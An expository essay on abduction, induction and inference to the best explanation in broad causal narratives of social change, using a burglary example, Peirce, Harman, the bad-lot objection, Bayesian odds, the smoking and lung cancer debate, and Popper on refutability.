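# Abduction and Induction in Broad Causal Explanations of Society

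## Deduction, induction and abduction, and what a broad causal narrative claims

Abduction is reasoning from facts to a hypothesis because the hypothesis would explain them. A doctor reasons this way from a patient's symptoms to a disease, and a historian from empty treasuries and mutinous soldiers to an account of why an empire fell. Philosophers distinguish abduction from deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and from induction, which goes from observed cases or frequencies to further cases or a general rule without appeal to what explains them.

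Historians, economists and journalists often explain why crime fell across a country, why a state collapsed or why teenagers became unhappier. Such changes seldom happen twice in the same form, and nobody can rerun them, so these explanations rely mostly on abduction. Critics object that an explanation of this kind can fit any outcome, and that its author tends to notice only the evidence that supports it. Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on whether the author has used deduction, induction or abduction, and a small case shows the difference more clearly than a large historical one.

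### One fall in burglary, explained three ways

Suppose the police in a town recorded 400 burglaries in one year and 200 five years later. In between, the council paid for new door and window locks in the older streets. Why did burglary fall?

A deductive answer needs a general law. If burglary falls in every town that fits new locks to its older houses, and this town fitted them, then burglary fell there. Anyone who accepts both premises but denies the conclusion contradicts themselves. In 1942 the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that explanations in history have the same form as explanations in physics. The historian states the prior conditions, adds a law, and derives the event. Kuukkanen reports in *Philosophy of History and Historiography* that critics replied that the laws available to historians are either too general to explain much or too specific to count as laws. The lock law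 has the same problem. It is almost certainly false as stated, since burglary must have risen in some town that fitted locks. Restricting it to "towns of this size, with streets like these, in these years" may leave a law that applies to only one town.

An inductive answer starts with a count. Suppose that 100 towns fitted new locks and burglary fell in 80 of them. This town fitted locks, so burglary there probably fell, as the police figures had already shown. The count supports that expectation but doesn't explain why burglary fell, because it may also have fallen in 80 out of every 100 towns that fitted no locks. Comparing the two groups of towns would help a great deal. But towns rich enough to buy locks may also have hired more police. Wealth would then be a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect and so can create a misleading link. A researcher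 who concludes that the locks produced the difference has to dismiss this possibility, which means arguing about what explains the frequencies, and that goes beyond induction.

An abductive answer starts with the particulars. Burglaries fell in the older streets a few months after fitters replaced the locks there, while thefts from cars stayed level. New locks would explain all of that. Rival explanations are that the police arrested a busy gang or that residents stopped reporting burglaries. Either would account for the lower total, but neither explains why burglaries fell only in the refitted streets. The investigator therefore concludes that the new locks caused the fall. Of the deductive, inductive and abductive answers, only the abductive one both rests on the facts of the case and names a cause. It is also the most vulnerable to explanations the investigator failed to consider.

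### Where the lines run

Igor Douven's *Abduction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) distinguishes induction from abduction by what the reasoner appeals to. In both, the conclusion can be false even when every premise is true. An inductive reasoner appeals only to observed frequencies or statistics. In Douven's example, the reasoner knows that 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French and that Louise is a Flemish college student, and infers that she speaks both. An abductive reasoner appeals, explicitly or implicitly, to explanation.

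Induction relies only on statistics, while abduction can use statistics but also appeals to explanation. Somebody who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour may conclude that all elephants are grey. The reasoning is inductive if they simply extend the count, and abductive if they conclude it because the greyness of all elephants would best explain why they have never seen a white one. So the data alone don't show whether an argument about society is inductive or abductive. A paper full of regression tables may rely on abduction when its author names a cause.

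New facts can overturn both inductive and abductive conclusions. Douven imagines someone who knows that Tim and Harry ended their friendship in a terrible row, hears that the two were out jogging together, and infers that they have made up. This person then learns that Tim and Harry are former business partners who still have money matters to settle. The original premises are still true, but the inference no longer holds because making up is no longer clearly the best explanation of the jog. In the burglary case, the investigator might learn that the arrested gang lived in the older streets and worked close to home. New facts cannot overturn a deduction in this way, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when someone adds more.

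Many writers depart from these definitions and use "induction" for every inference that is not deductive. *The Great Divide*, a chapter on how to separate deduction from induction, describes one version of this usage, in which inductive arguments are simply "all the rest". Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, notes the broad usage and elsewhere seems to adopt it, defending explanatory reasoning on the ground that inductive arguments do not pretend to be infallible. In the broad sense, "historical explanations are merely inductive" means only that they are uncertain, whereas in the narrow sense it means that they rest on frequencies, which is untrue of most historical explanations.

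### Proposing a hypothesis and judging it

The term "abduction" comes from the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). Earlier logicians mostly sorted arguments into necessary and probable ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he came to think in the 1860s, by rearranging the lines of a syllogism, that probable arguments fell into two different classes. In deduction, we know that all the balls in an urn are red and that a handful came from the urn, and we conclude that the handful is red. Induction goes from sample to population. We know that the handful came from the urn and is red, and we conclude that all the balls in the urn are red. In abduction, we know that all the balls in the urn are red and that the handful is red, and we conclude that the handful came from the urn. This last conclusion is a guess, and a poor one if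 the room is full of urns with red balls, but abduction is the only one of the three that offers an explanation of where the handful came from.

Peirce's later and better-known version appears in *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* (1903), part of a series of lectures at Harvard. In paraphrase it runs:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

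The conclusion of an abduction is deliberately weak. Peirce described abduction as asserting its conclusion "only problematically or conjecturally". Applied to the burglary figures, the schema gives a reason to suspect the locks, but with the gang as the hypothesis it gives a reason to suspect the arrests. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) illustrates this with a flame that goes out in a vacuum. That would be a matter of course if burning combines a substance with oxygen, as Lavoisier held. It would also be a matter of course if burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, since a vacuum has no air to receive it. Both theories satisfy the schema, even though they contradict each other.

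Philosophers still disagree about what the schema is for. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that it cannot describe how anyone gets a new idea, because the hypothesis A already appears in the second line. Peirce had conceded this in his lecture. Frankfurt then considered reading the schema as a filter that picks out which hypotheses deserve a test, but rejected that too, because infinitely many hypotheses may account for any given fact. In *Peirce on Abduction*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Douven doubts this second objection because a hypothesis may entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, and perhaps only a handful of hypotheses explain it satisfactorily. On either reading, the schema yields only a candidate hypothesis.

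In Peirce's mature view the candidate then enters a sequence. Abduction proposes a hypothesis, deduction draws out what else must be the case if it is true, and induction checks whether those things are the case. Peirce's own summary, in *A Neglected Argument* (1908), was "Deduction Explicates; Induction evaluates". For the town, the investigator might reason that if locks kept burglars out, then forced entries should have dropped more than thefts through doors left open, and the streets that the fitters reached first should have improved first. The investigator then opens the records. If the patterns are there, the next step is to deduce more consequences and check those. If they are missing, the investigator goes back for a new hypothesis. (Peirce by this time used "induction" for the whole business of testing, which is wider than the definition above.)

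On a draft page of the 1908 essay, hosted on the transcription site FromThePage, Peirce wrote that the inquirer must choose beforehand the proposition to be tested, and that when inquirers neglect this rule their reasoning "degenerates into Retroduction", his other name for abduction. This rule is important for explanations of the past. An investigator who reads all the records and then remarks how well the locks explain them has repeated the abduction with more facts, without testing the lock hypothesis.

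Gilbert Harman's article "The Inference to the Best Explanation" (1965) describes an inference from the premise that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other to the conclusion that it is true. The reasoner must be able to reject the alternatives. Harman suggested that the better hypothesis is simpler, more plausible, less ad hoc or explains more, but declined to say more about how to weigh these considerations against each other. Later writers softened the conclusion to "probably true" but kept the comparison. Cabrera contrasts this inference, which compares hypotheses and leads to belief, with Peirce's schema, which involves no comparison with rivals and leads only to a suspicion. Most philosophers now use "abduction" for Harman's kind of inference. It is more convenient to use "abduction" for both suggesting and judging hypotheses, and "inference to the best explanation"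 only for judging them.

People who confuse Peirce's and Harman's accounts of abduction make it look stronger than it is when they draw Harman's conclusion from Peirce's premises. Popular writing about social change very often does this, as in "New locks would explain the fall, so new locks caused it", without comparing the explanation with any other. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they conclude that abduction is worthless because a clever person can always invent another story to fit the same facts. That is a fair objection to treating Peirce's schema as proof, which Peirce did not do, but it is much weaker against a comparison in which the facts fit one story well and the other badly. Even then, the best hypothesis anyone has thought of may be false, a serious difficulty that philosophers call the problem of the bad lot.

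Accepting a hypothesis as the best explanation requires knowing what it competes with. Harman later raised a further difficulty in *Competition for Evidential Support*, observing that competing hypotheses need not contradict each other. For example, locks and arrests can both have reduced burglary, whereas the oxygen and phlogiston theories of burning cannot both be right. Compatible hypotheses are normal in social explanation, and disputes over "the" cause are often about how much each cause contributed.

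### What a broad causal narrative adds

A broad causal narrative is a linked set of causal claims offered to explain a large, usually one-time social change. For example, an invented narrative might explain a thirty-year fall in a country's burglaries as follows. Rising incomes let households buy better locks and alarms, and cheap imports made stolen televisions hardly worth selling. Fewer teenage boys therefore took up burglary, and with fewer experienced burglars to learn from, fewer still took it up in the next generation.

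Historians distinguish a narrative from a chronicle, which lists events in order of date. On Kuukkanen's minimal conception, a narrative has a beginning, a middle and an end and shows how connected events unfold. Many philosophers add that the connections are causal. A narrator also works backwards from a known end. The philosopher Arthur Danto's example is the sentence "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618", which is true but which nobody could have known in 1618. The narrator of the burglary story likewise knows that the fall lasted thirty years before choosing where to begin.

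Four features of these narratives affect how well anyone can support them. Not all of them harm induction, but the small number of cases does, and it does the most harm. Induction relies on frequencies, which can't be estimated from a change that happened only once. A researcher can widen the class from "the collapse of this state" to "collapses of states", but each step adds cases that are less like the original, so the frequency becomes a worse guide to it.

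Having many possible causes makes the shortage of cases worse. Suppose state collapse has ten candidate causes, each present or absent. They can combine in 1,024 ways, but the world has only about 200 countries. Most combinations will never occur, so nobody can tell from observed cases alone what each factor does when the others stay the same.

An experimenter gets round this by creating the missing cases, for instance by assigning locks to streets at random so that other influences balance out. Kuukkanen notes that historians can neither manipulate earlier conditions nor experiment on the past, so they have to use thought experiments instead, such as asking whether the First World War would still have broken out if nobody had assassinated Franz Ferdinand in 1914. The philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation clarifies what such questions mean, since it treats something as a cause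 if changing it would have changed the outcome, but it does not provide the answers. A historian who thinks that war would have come anyway is relying on some view of how armed alliances generally behave, and so is indirectly relying on induction again.

The fourth feature, the linking of many claims, weakens the narrative as a whole. If each of four links has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the entire chain has a chance of about 41 per cent, however smoothly it reads. But some of the links recur, so induction may support them even when it cannot support the whole narrative. Nobody has a sample of thirty-year national declines in burglary, but there may well be dozens of towns in which somebody measured burglary before and after new locks were installed.

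An author who gets every causal link right still chooses which causes to include. The historian E. H. Carr imagined that Jones, driving home drunk from a party in a car with bad brakes, runs over and kills Robinson at a blind corner as Robinson goes out to buy cigarettes. Robinson would have lived if he hadn't smoked, so his smoking is a cause by the what-if test. Carr refused to count it as a significant one because it doesn't generalise to other cases: discouraging smoking is no way to reduce road accidents. Two narrators can therefore accept the same facts and tell different causal stories, because one wants to know what made the difference that night and the other wants to know how to prevent similar deaths.

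### Weighing one explanation against another

To say how strongly a fact supports one narrative over its rival, some philosophers turn to probability. Dellsén treats abductive reasoning as a family of strategies that approximate probabilistic reasoning, and the central rule of such reasoning is short. Bayes's rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once evidence E is in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

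Write the rule once for each of two hypotheses, divide one line by the other, and P(E) cancels. What remains is the odds form:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = ( P(H1) / P(H2) ) × ( P(E | H1) / P(E | H2) )

P(H1) is the prior, the probability someone gives H1 before considering the evidence. P(E | H1) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H1 is true. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours H1 over H2. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

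Suppose an investigator is comparing two explanations for a fall in burglaries, that locks caused most of it and that arrests did. Before seeing a map of the burglaries, the investigator thinks arrests are three times as probable, so the prior odds of locks to arrests are 1 to 3. The map shows that the fall was concentrated in the streets with refitted locks. The investigator would give a pattern like that a probability of 60 per cent if locks caused most of the fall, and 10 per cent if arrests did, since the gang might have favoured those streets by chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, and the new odds are 6 to 3, or 2 to 1 in favour of locks.

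The arithmetic shows that Peirce's schema leaves out the comparison with rival explanations. "If A were true, C would be a matter of course" means that the likelihood under A is high. Calling C surprising adds that it was improbable on the observer's earlier beliefs, so A gains ground on those beliefs. But A gains nothing on a rival that would make C equally probable, because the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The lower total of 200 burglaries therefore doesn't help to distinguish between locks and arrests, but the map does.

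A good explanation does not have to make the event probable either. Dellsén imagines a new geological theory that gives an earthquake in a certain city next week a chance of 0.1 per cent, when every other theory puts it below 0.00001 per cent. If the earthquake happens, the likelihood ratio favours the new theory over each of the others by more than 10,000, even though the new theory implied that the earthquake would almost certainly not happen. Likewise, an explanation of a revolution can be right without showing that the revolution was inevitable.

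For the town, an investigator can base the prior on frequencies, such as how often lock schemes and arrests have cut burglary elsewhere. For a one-time national change there may be nothing comparable to count, so the prior depends on judgement, and people's judgements differ. Someone who started with odds of 60 to 1 against the locks would accept the same map and the same ratio of 6, and end at 10 to 1 against.

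The odds also compare only the hypotheses that somebody has written down. Suppose the investigator's priors were 20 per cent for locks, 60 per cent for arrests and 20 per cent for causes nobody has yet thought of, any of which would have produced the map as readily as locks. The odds of locks against arrests are still 2 to 1, but the probability that locks were the main cause is 40 per cent.

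## Logical analysis: when the best available explanation may be believed

The textbook rule for Harman's inference to the best explanation is to accept as true whichever candidate explains the evidence best. An investigator who finds that new locks explain a fall in burglary better than arrests do, and concludes that locks caused the fall, is applying this rule. Douven, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this version of abduction "manifestly defective". Its premise only compares the candidates with each other, but its conclusion is that the best one is true, even though the best one may still be a poor explanation.

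In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised the bad-lot objection to inferring that the best available explanation is true. People can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has formulated, so even if they rank the candidates perfectly, the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To trust the inference, they would also have to believe that the true explanation is usually among the candidates, and van Fraassen thought it implausible that people have a special ability to come up with it.

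Good scientists have worked from bad lots, in which every available explanation was false. In the nineteenth century Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different theory of how parents pass traits to their offspring. All three theories were false, as Dellsén points out, and nobody formulated the chromosome theory, which explains heredity better, until the early twentieth century. Anyone who chose among the three in 1895 would have chosen a false theory, whatever their standard of explanation. The burglary investigator could make the same mistake. The council may also have put gates across the alleys behind the older streets in the month when it paid for the locks. If the gates were the real cause and nobody mentions them, the investigator will choose locks over arrests and be wrong.

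### Replies to the objection

One repair is to add "none of these" to the list, so that some item on it must be true, but nobody can properly rank this item against the others because it has no definite likelihood. If neither locks nor arrests nor under-reporting caused the fall in burglaries, the cause might be gated alleys, which would produce much the same map of burglaries as locks, or a collapse in the price of stolen goods, which would produce a very different one. Douven makes the same point about physics, where "neither Einstein's theory nor Lorentz's" is a hypothesis without concrete predictions.

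He allows that the repair may sometimes work, and in social research it works when arithmetic guarantees a complete list of possible explanations. The number of burglaries in police records is the number committed multiplied by the share that the police record. If the recorded total halves, then fewer burglaries took place, or the police recorded a smaller share, or both. A survey that asks households whether they have been burgled can help decide which. The investigator then has a complete list of possible answers to whether burglary fell, but not to why it fell.

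Alan Musgrave and Peter Lipton, the best-known recent defender of inference to the best explanation, proposed a different amendment, that the winner must be good enough as well as best. An investigator whose only candidates were sunspots and witchcraft could then reject both. Nobody has supplied a criterion for "good enough", however, and Dellsén objects that the requirement fails in the cases that matter, because scientists who accepted theories that were later rejected must have thought them good enough at the time. The danger comes from false explanations that people find excellent, and a well-told story about a whole society easily seems excellent to the person telling it.

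Lipton also argued that the objection undermines itself. To rank explanations reliably, scientists need many true background theories, which they obtained through earlier rounds of the same kind of inference. Anyone who grants that they rank well must therefore grant that they often think of true hypotheses. Dellsén replies that people can rank competently relative to whatever background theories they hold, true or false. Geologists who rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift reasoned well from a geophysics in which continents could not move as fast as his theory required. When the geophysics changed in the 1950s, geologists reasoning just as competently favoured drift. Lipton's argument gives even less support to explanations of society, since social scientists have fewer settled background theories than geologists do.

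Jonah Schupbach defended the original rule in 2014, arguing that the objection, if it worked, would threaten every form of inference, and that it faults this one for not doing something it was never meant to do. He is right that a method for choosing among hypotheses is not a method for finding them. But someone who wants to know whether locks caused the fall needs both, because even a flawless choice from a poor list doesn't give them an answer.

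Theo Kuipers instead weakens the conclusion. When one candidate explains the evidence better than the others, he infers only that it is closer to the truth than they are. This avoids the bad-lot objection entirely, because both premise and conclusion are comparative. Historians can always draw this kind of conclusion, and the evidence often justifies nothing stronger. But it may be too weak to act on. Dellsén's example is climate policy, which governments base on the conviction that the theory of human-caused warming is almost certainly true, or close enough, rather than on the finding that it beats the other available theories.

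Dellsén's own proposal, explanatory consolidation, describes how a comparative conclusion can become an absolute one over time. As evidence accumulates that the hypothesis explains, it becomes less plausible that some unknown alternative could explain all of it equally well. Repeated failures to devise a better alternative also support the absolute conclusion. In the burglary example, the investigator who had seen the map gave locks a probability of 40 per cent, arrests 20 per cent and causes nobody had thought of 40 per cent. Suppose the investigator then reads the council's minutes and interviews residents, looking for anything else that changed in the older streets, and finds nothing. If such a search would have uncovered an unknown cause three times in four, the weight given to unknown causes falls by three-quarters. The probability of locks rises to 57 per cent, although the investigator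 has learned nothing new about locks. If the search would have succeeded only one time in ten, it rises only to 42 per cent.

For explanations of society, I would put the most trust in Kuipers's modest conclusion and Dellsén's slow one.

Consolidation depends on how thoroughly researchers have searched for rival explanations, and that search is much harder for a national change than for a change in a few streets. Thousands of things change in a country over thirty years, and researchers who already favour one explanation may not look hard for others.

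### Is abduction a separate kind of inference?

Harman argued in 1965 that induction is a kind of abduction. On this view, someone who has seen many elephants, all grey, can infer that all elephants are grey only if this explains the sample better than rival explanations do, such as that somebody biased the sample. A pollster who finds that 55 per cent of 1,000 respondents trust the courts must also consider whether the sample is biased. If people who distrust the courts also hang up on pollsters, the figure is weak evidence of trust in the courts nationally.

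A pollster who draws names at random can generalise by calculation, without thinking about explanations. But random drawing is valuable because it rules out most rival explanations of the sample. Harman therefore seems largely right about why the generalisation deserves trust, though he is less convincing about how people reach it.

*Does Abductive Reasoning really exist?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes the opposite reduction, of abduction to induction and deduction. Suppose a patient with a fever, a cough and weakness concludes that they have flu. On the post's account, the patient uses induction to estimate from past cases the probability of each disease given those symptoms, and deduction to pick the most probable one. One commenter imagined a world where a thousand equally common diseases cause the same three symptoms. The patient there would have no reason to suspect flu,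 which suggests that the inference in our world depends largely on how common each disease is. Other commenters objected that induction extends what people have observed and cannot infer a hidden mechanism, and that Bayes's rule weighs hypotheses but does not generate them. The poster accepted that evaluating every possible hypothesis at once "is far from the human experience".

That concession matters a great deal for one-time social changes, where there are no past cases from which to estimate probabilities and researchers must first think of possible causes.

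John Norton reaches a related conclusion in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021). He argues that no general rule of inference to the best explanation exists, because philosophers cannot define "explain" or "best" precisely enough to apply one. Instead, facts about the subject warrant each inference. His claim is narrower than the LessWrong argument, since he doesn't try to rebuild every abduction from induction and deduction. He denies that being a good explanation gives a hypothesis any support of its own. Proofs and simulations can also address whether it gives any.

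### How the losing explanations lose

Norton's evidence comes from famous scientific cases, including Darwin on species, Lavoisier on oxygen and Einstein on the orbit of Mercury. He found that the winning explanations typically won because their competitors failed, not because they had the special merit he had expected to find. A competitor failed either because the evidence contradicted it or because its supporters had to assume something for which they had no evidence, which Norton calls an evidential debt.

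Evidence contradicted the particle theory of light. Newton's followers held that light consists of particles that speed up on entering water, while wave theorists held that light slows down. Around 1850, Fizeau and Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. The case of Mercury instead turned on an unsupported assumption. The planet's orbit drifts slightly in a way that Newton's theory did not account for, and Hugo von Seeliger suggested that a cloud of matter near the sun was responsible, but nobody showed that the cloud contained enough matter. If someone had, his explanation would have been perfectly good, and the elegance of Einstein's theory would not have been enough reason to prefer it.

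The Big Bang accounts neatly for the cosmic background radiation discovered in 1964, but that was not enough to establish the theory, because almost any theory of the universe that includes electrically charged matter allows for some background radiation. Astronomers spent years establishing that the radiation had a particular thermal form, and then had to show that the competing theories could not produce radiation of that form.

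Most of Norton's cases are famous successes, so they cannot show how often the same method misleads. In one of them, it misled the physicist Philipp Lenard. In the 1890s he observed that cathode rays, the beams inside an early vacuum tube, travel through a space emptied of gas. He concluded that they were not a process in matter and must therefore be a process in the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. J. J. Thomson showed that the rays behave as charged particles, an option Lenard had left out when he chose between matter and ether. Thomson's explanation was also incomplete, since quantum theory later gave those particles wave-like properties. Elimination therefore does not answer the bad-lot objection, because nobody can eliminate a rival they haven't considered.

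A reader of a broad causal narrative should look for facts that count against its rivals. *The Epicurean technique of meeting claims with more claims* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) recommends answering an unsupported explanation with at least two more, and illustrates the rule with the moon. Epicurus thought that the moon might shine by its own light or might reflect the sun's. The moon's bright side always faces the sun, as it must if the light is reflected, but this would be an enormous coincidence if the moon shone by its own light.

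### Why here rather than there

A good way to find facts that separate rival explanations is to ask why something happened rather than something else. Lipton observed that people who ask why something happened often want to know this. He argued that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. The usual example is paresis, a late complication of syphilis that most people with syphilis never develop. Jones's syphilis doesn't show that he was bound to get paresis, but it does explain why he got it and Smith, who never had syphilis, did not.

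"Why did burglary fall in this town?" has dozens of possible answers, including rising wages. Asking why it fell in the refitted streets rather than in the streets next to them leaves far fewer, and rules out wages, which rose in both. A historian can likewise ask why a revolution broke out in one country rather than its neighbour, or in one decade rather than the one before, and each comparison points to different causes.

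Contrasts of this kind connect abduction to John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century method of difference, which applies when two cases differ in only one circumstance and the effect occurs in only one of them. That circumstance is then the cause, or part of it. Lipton's main example was Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at a Vienna maternity hospital in the 1840s, where far more mothers died of childbed fever in one division than in the other. Semmelweis spent years checking differences between the divisions. He eventually noticed that doctors and students came to deliveries from autopsies only in the deadlier division. He made them disinfect their hands with chloride of lime, and the excess deaths disappeared.

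Lipton presented this as inference to the best explanation, while Norton regards it as a use of Mill's method that doesn't rely on explanation. I think Norton describes the decisive test correctly.

But Semmelweis had to suspect contaminated hands as a cause before he could use the method to test the effect of washing them. He also changed one factor at a time, which researchers cannot do with a whole country.

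Contrasts also cannot detect a cause that affected both cases. If rising wages cut burglary across the whole town, a comparison between neighbouring streets would miss their effect, and the locks would account only for the difference between streets. Explaining that difference is therefore not enough to explain the whole fall in burglary.

### Smoking and lung cancer

The link between smoking and lung cancer is perhaps the most successful abduction about a population. Nobody could ethically assign people to smoke for decades, so there was no randomised trial, and researchers had to eliminate rival explanations by other means. They started from the steep rise in lung cancer deaths in the first half of the twentieth century. Doll and Hill (1950) named two main possible causes, tobacco and air pollution from cars, tarred roads, factories and coal fires. Cigarette smoking had greatly increased,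 but so had some of the pollution, and Doll and Hill considered such matching trends no more than suggestive.

Comparisons between people were more informative. Burney (1959), then the US Surgeon General, reported yearly lung-cancer deaths of 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among those smoking more than 25 cigarettes a day. Smokers who quit lowered their risk, most of all if they had quit at least a decade earlier. Air pollution does not explain this gradient unless people who smoke more also breathe dirtier air.

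*Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) lists several other explanations that critics offered. Better diagnosis and an ageing population might account for the rise in recorded deaths. Patients might misreport their smoking, and studies might recruit unrepresentative people. The critics also pointed out that most smokers never get lung cancer. This shows that smoking does not always cause the disease, but it can still be a cause, just as syphilis causes paresis even though few people with syphilis develop it.

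The statistician Ronald Fisher, the most eminent critic of the claim that smoking causes cancer, suggested that early, undetected cancer might irritate people into smoking, or that some gene might cause both. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he complained that later research had mostly repeated the same kind of observation. His complaint was logically sound. If a gene would produce the same association as smoking, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1, and it remains 1 after nineteen more studies of the same design.

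Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), answered the critics one by one. Joseph Berkson had argued that the studies following smokers and non-smokers over time might have started with unusually healthy non-smokers. If that fully explained the gap in death rates, the gap should have narrowed as the studies went on, but it widened. Zwahlen reads such steps as informal likelihood ratios.

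A hidden factor such as Fisher's gene was harder to dismiss, because nobody could say what it was. Cornfield and colleagues asked how strong it would have to be. Suppose that smoking does nothing, that a share p1 of smokers and p0 of non-smokers carry the factor, and that the risk of lung cancer is r1 for carriers and r0 for everyone else. Then:

smokers' risk / non-smokers' risk = ( p1 × r1 + (1 − p1) × r0 ) / ( p0 × r1 + (1 − p0) × r0 )

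If the factor is more common among smokers, this ratio is largest when r0 is zero, meaning only carriers get the disease, and it then equals p1 / p0. The factor must therefore be more common among smokers by at least the same multiple as lung cancer is. The ratio also cannot exceed r1 / r0, so the factor must multiply the risk of cancer at least as much as smoking appears to.

For a gene alone to explain why smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If a gene multiplied the risk by ten, and half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers carried it, smokers would have only 2.9 times the risk of non-smokers. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk, so at most one non-smoker in 60 could carry a factor that explained the difference. Cornfield and colleagues concluded that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

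Later evidence supports Fisher's guess that some genes affect both smoking and lung cancer, and also the conclusion that smoking causes the disease. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a study, published by Hammond in 1964, that matched 36,975 smokers with non-smokers on age, residence, drinking, health and much else. The ratio of lung-cancer deaths was 9.17, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.04 to 18.28, so even at the low end, a gene that explained the whole ratio would have to be at least five times as common among smokers. In 2012 VanderWeele and colleagues found variants on chromosome 15 that influence smoking and also affect lung cancer directly. At a given level of smoking, two copies raise the odds of lung cancer by a factor of 1.7. Because lung cancer is rare, the risk rises by about the same factor, so such a gene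 could not produce a ratio of nine however unevenly smokers and non-smokers carried it.

In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, Doll's co-author, set out nine things to consider before treating an association as causal, including its strength and consistency. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* records that Hill thought any rival cause tied closely enough to smoking to explain the association "should be easily detectable". He partly agreed with Fisher about repetition, and gave more weight to similar results from quite different kinds of study. Hill called it the fundamental question whether anything else would explain the facts as well as cause and effect does, or better. In *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences*, Ward (2009) argues that Hill's considerations are neither deductive nor inductive, make sense only as part of an inference to the best explanation, and support very weak conclusions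 on their own. In the case of smoking, the arithmetic of Cornfield and colleagues supported them.

A large effect does not justify believing an explanation unless its main rivals have been considered. Zhang and Small recount how Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The vitamin C patients lived about 210 days on average and the others about 50. But the comparison did not allow for the stage of the disease, and there was evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminal much earlier. Randomised trials later found no benefit. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) likewise attributes the strength of the case against smoking partly to Cornfield and colleagues having already considered rival explanations, including age, sex, city living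 and changes in diagnosis.

Ratios of nine are rare in social research, where a weak confounder can often explain away an association. Zhang and Small cite a 1987 study in which pregnant women with a medium caffeine intake had 2.3 times the risk of having a baby with low birth weight. The confidence interval started at 1.1, so a hidden difference of 10 per cent in risk would have been enough to undo the finding, and a later randomised trial of decaffeinated coffee found no effect. A modest difference can still be convincing if chance decided who was affected. Darrin Lehman and colleagues studied people who had lost a spouse or child in a car crash four to seven years earlier, and included only drivers who were not to blame. Of the bereaved, 31 per cent reported a persistent low mood, against 10 per cent of matched controls. The confidence interval for this difference ran from 6 to 41 percentage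 points, so a hidden difference of 6 points would be enough to explain it away. Few of the usual confounders could produce even that much, because blameless drivers should differ little from other drivers.

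## Can a broad causal narrative be refuted?

Fisher's suggestion that a gene caused both smoking and lung cancer became possible to refute once Cornfield and colleagues worked out how much more common the gene would have to be among smokers to explain the link. Few broad causal narratives imply anything so definite. Critics therefore object that no evidence could count against such a narrative, so its agreement with the facts gives it very little support.

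The philosopher Karl Popper gave the objection its best-known form in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1962). He recalled that in Vienna in 1919, his friends who admired Marx, Freud or the psychologist Alfred Adler were impressed that these thinkers' theories seemed to explain everything. Popper once described to Adler the case of a child Adler had never seen, and Adler readily explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings. The theory could explain any behaviour, even opposite ones. A man who pushes a child into the water to drown it feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while a man who dies trying to save the child feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue.

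Popper thought Einstein's theory of gravitation was different because it could have failed a test. It implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so that stars near the sun's edge appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this during the eclipse of 1919, and a clear absence of the shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out certain events, and the more it rules out, the better it is.

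Popper thought that Freud's and Adler's theories could not be tested at all, but that Marx's theory of history made some early predictions about the coming revolution that were testable and turned out to be false. He said Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Kuukkanen reports similar complaints about "speculative" philosophies of history, which look for the direction or laws of history as a whole. Patrick Gardiner, for example, accused them of overriding facts and relying on vague and tautological hypotheses.

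Hempel said that historians typically offer "explanation sketches", because they rarely state the general laws he required. *Explanation Sketches* (1965) quotes his definition of a sketch as "a more or less vague indication of the laws and initial conditions" that needs further research to fill it out. Roth (2017), in *Essentially narrative explanations*, describes two related reasons why philosophers distrust narratives. The first is that narratives have no recognised logical form, so a reader cannot check the step from the earlier events to the outcome as one would check a proof. The second is that it is then unclear how anyone could judge one narrative better than another. Roth thinks that both worries have answers.

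Alan Forrester, a blogger who follows Popper, goes furthest. His post *Abduction: a philosophical scam* denies that abduction is an inference at all.

The claim that a broad causal narrative cannot be refuted mixes three different charges. The first is that abduction, as a form of inference, is untestable. The second is that a particular author has told a story so loosely that it fits any outcome. The third, which Popper made against the Marxists, is that the story was testable and failed, but its defenders revised it to save it.

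### Rules of inference forbid nothing

Abduction is indeed untestable as a rule of inference, but so is every other rule. A rule tells people how to get from some claims to others. It makes no claim about the world, so no observation can contradict it. (Popper's own rule, that a scientific theory must be refutable, is not refutable either.)

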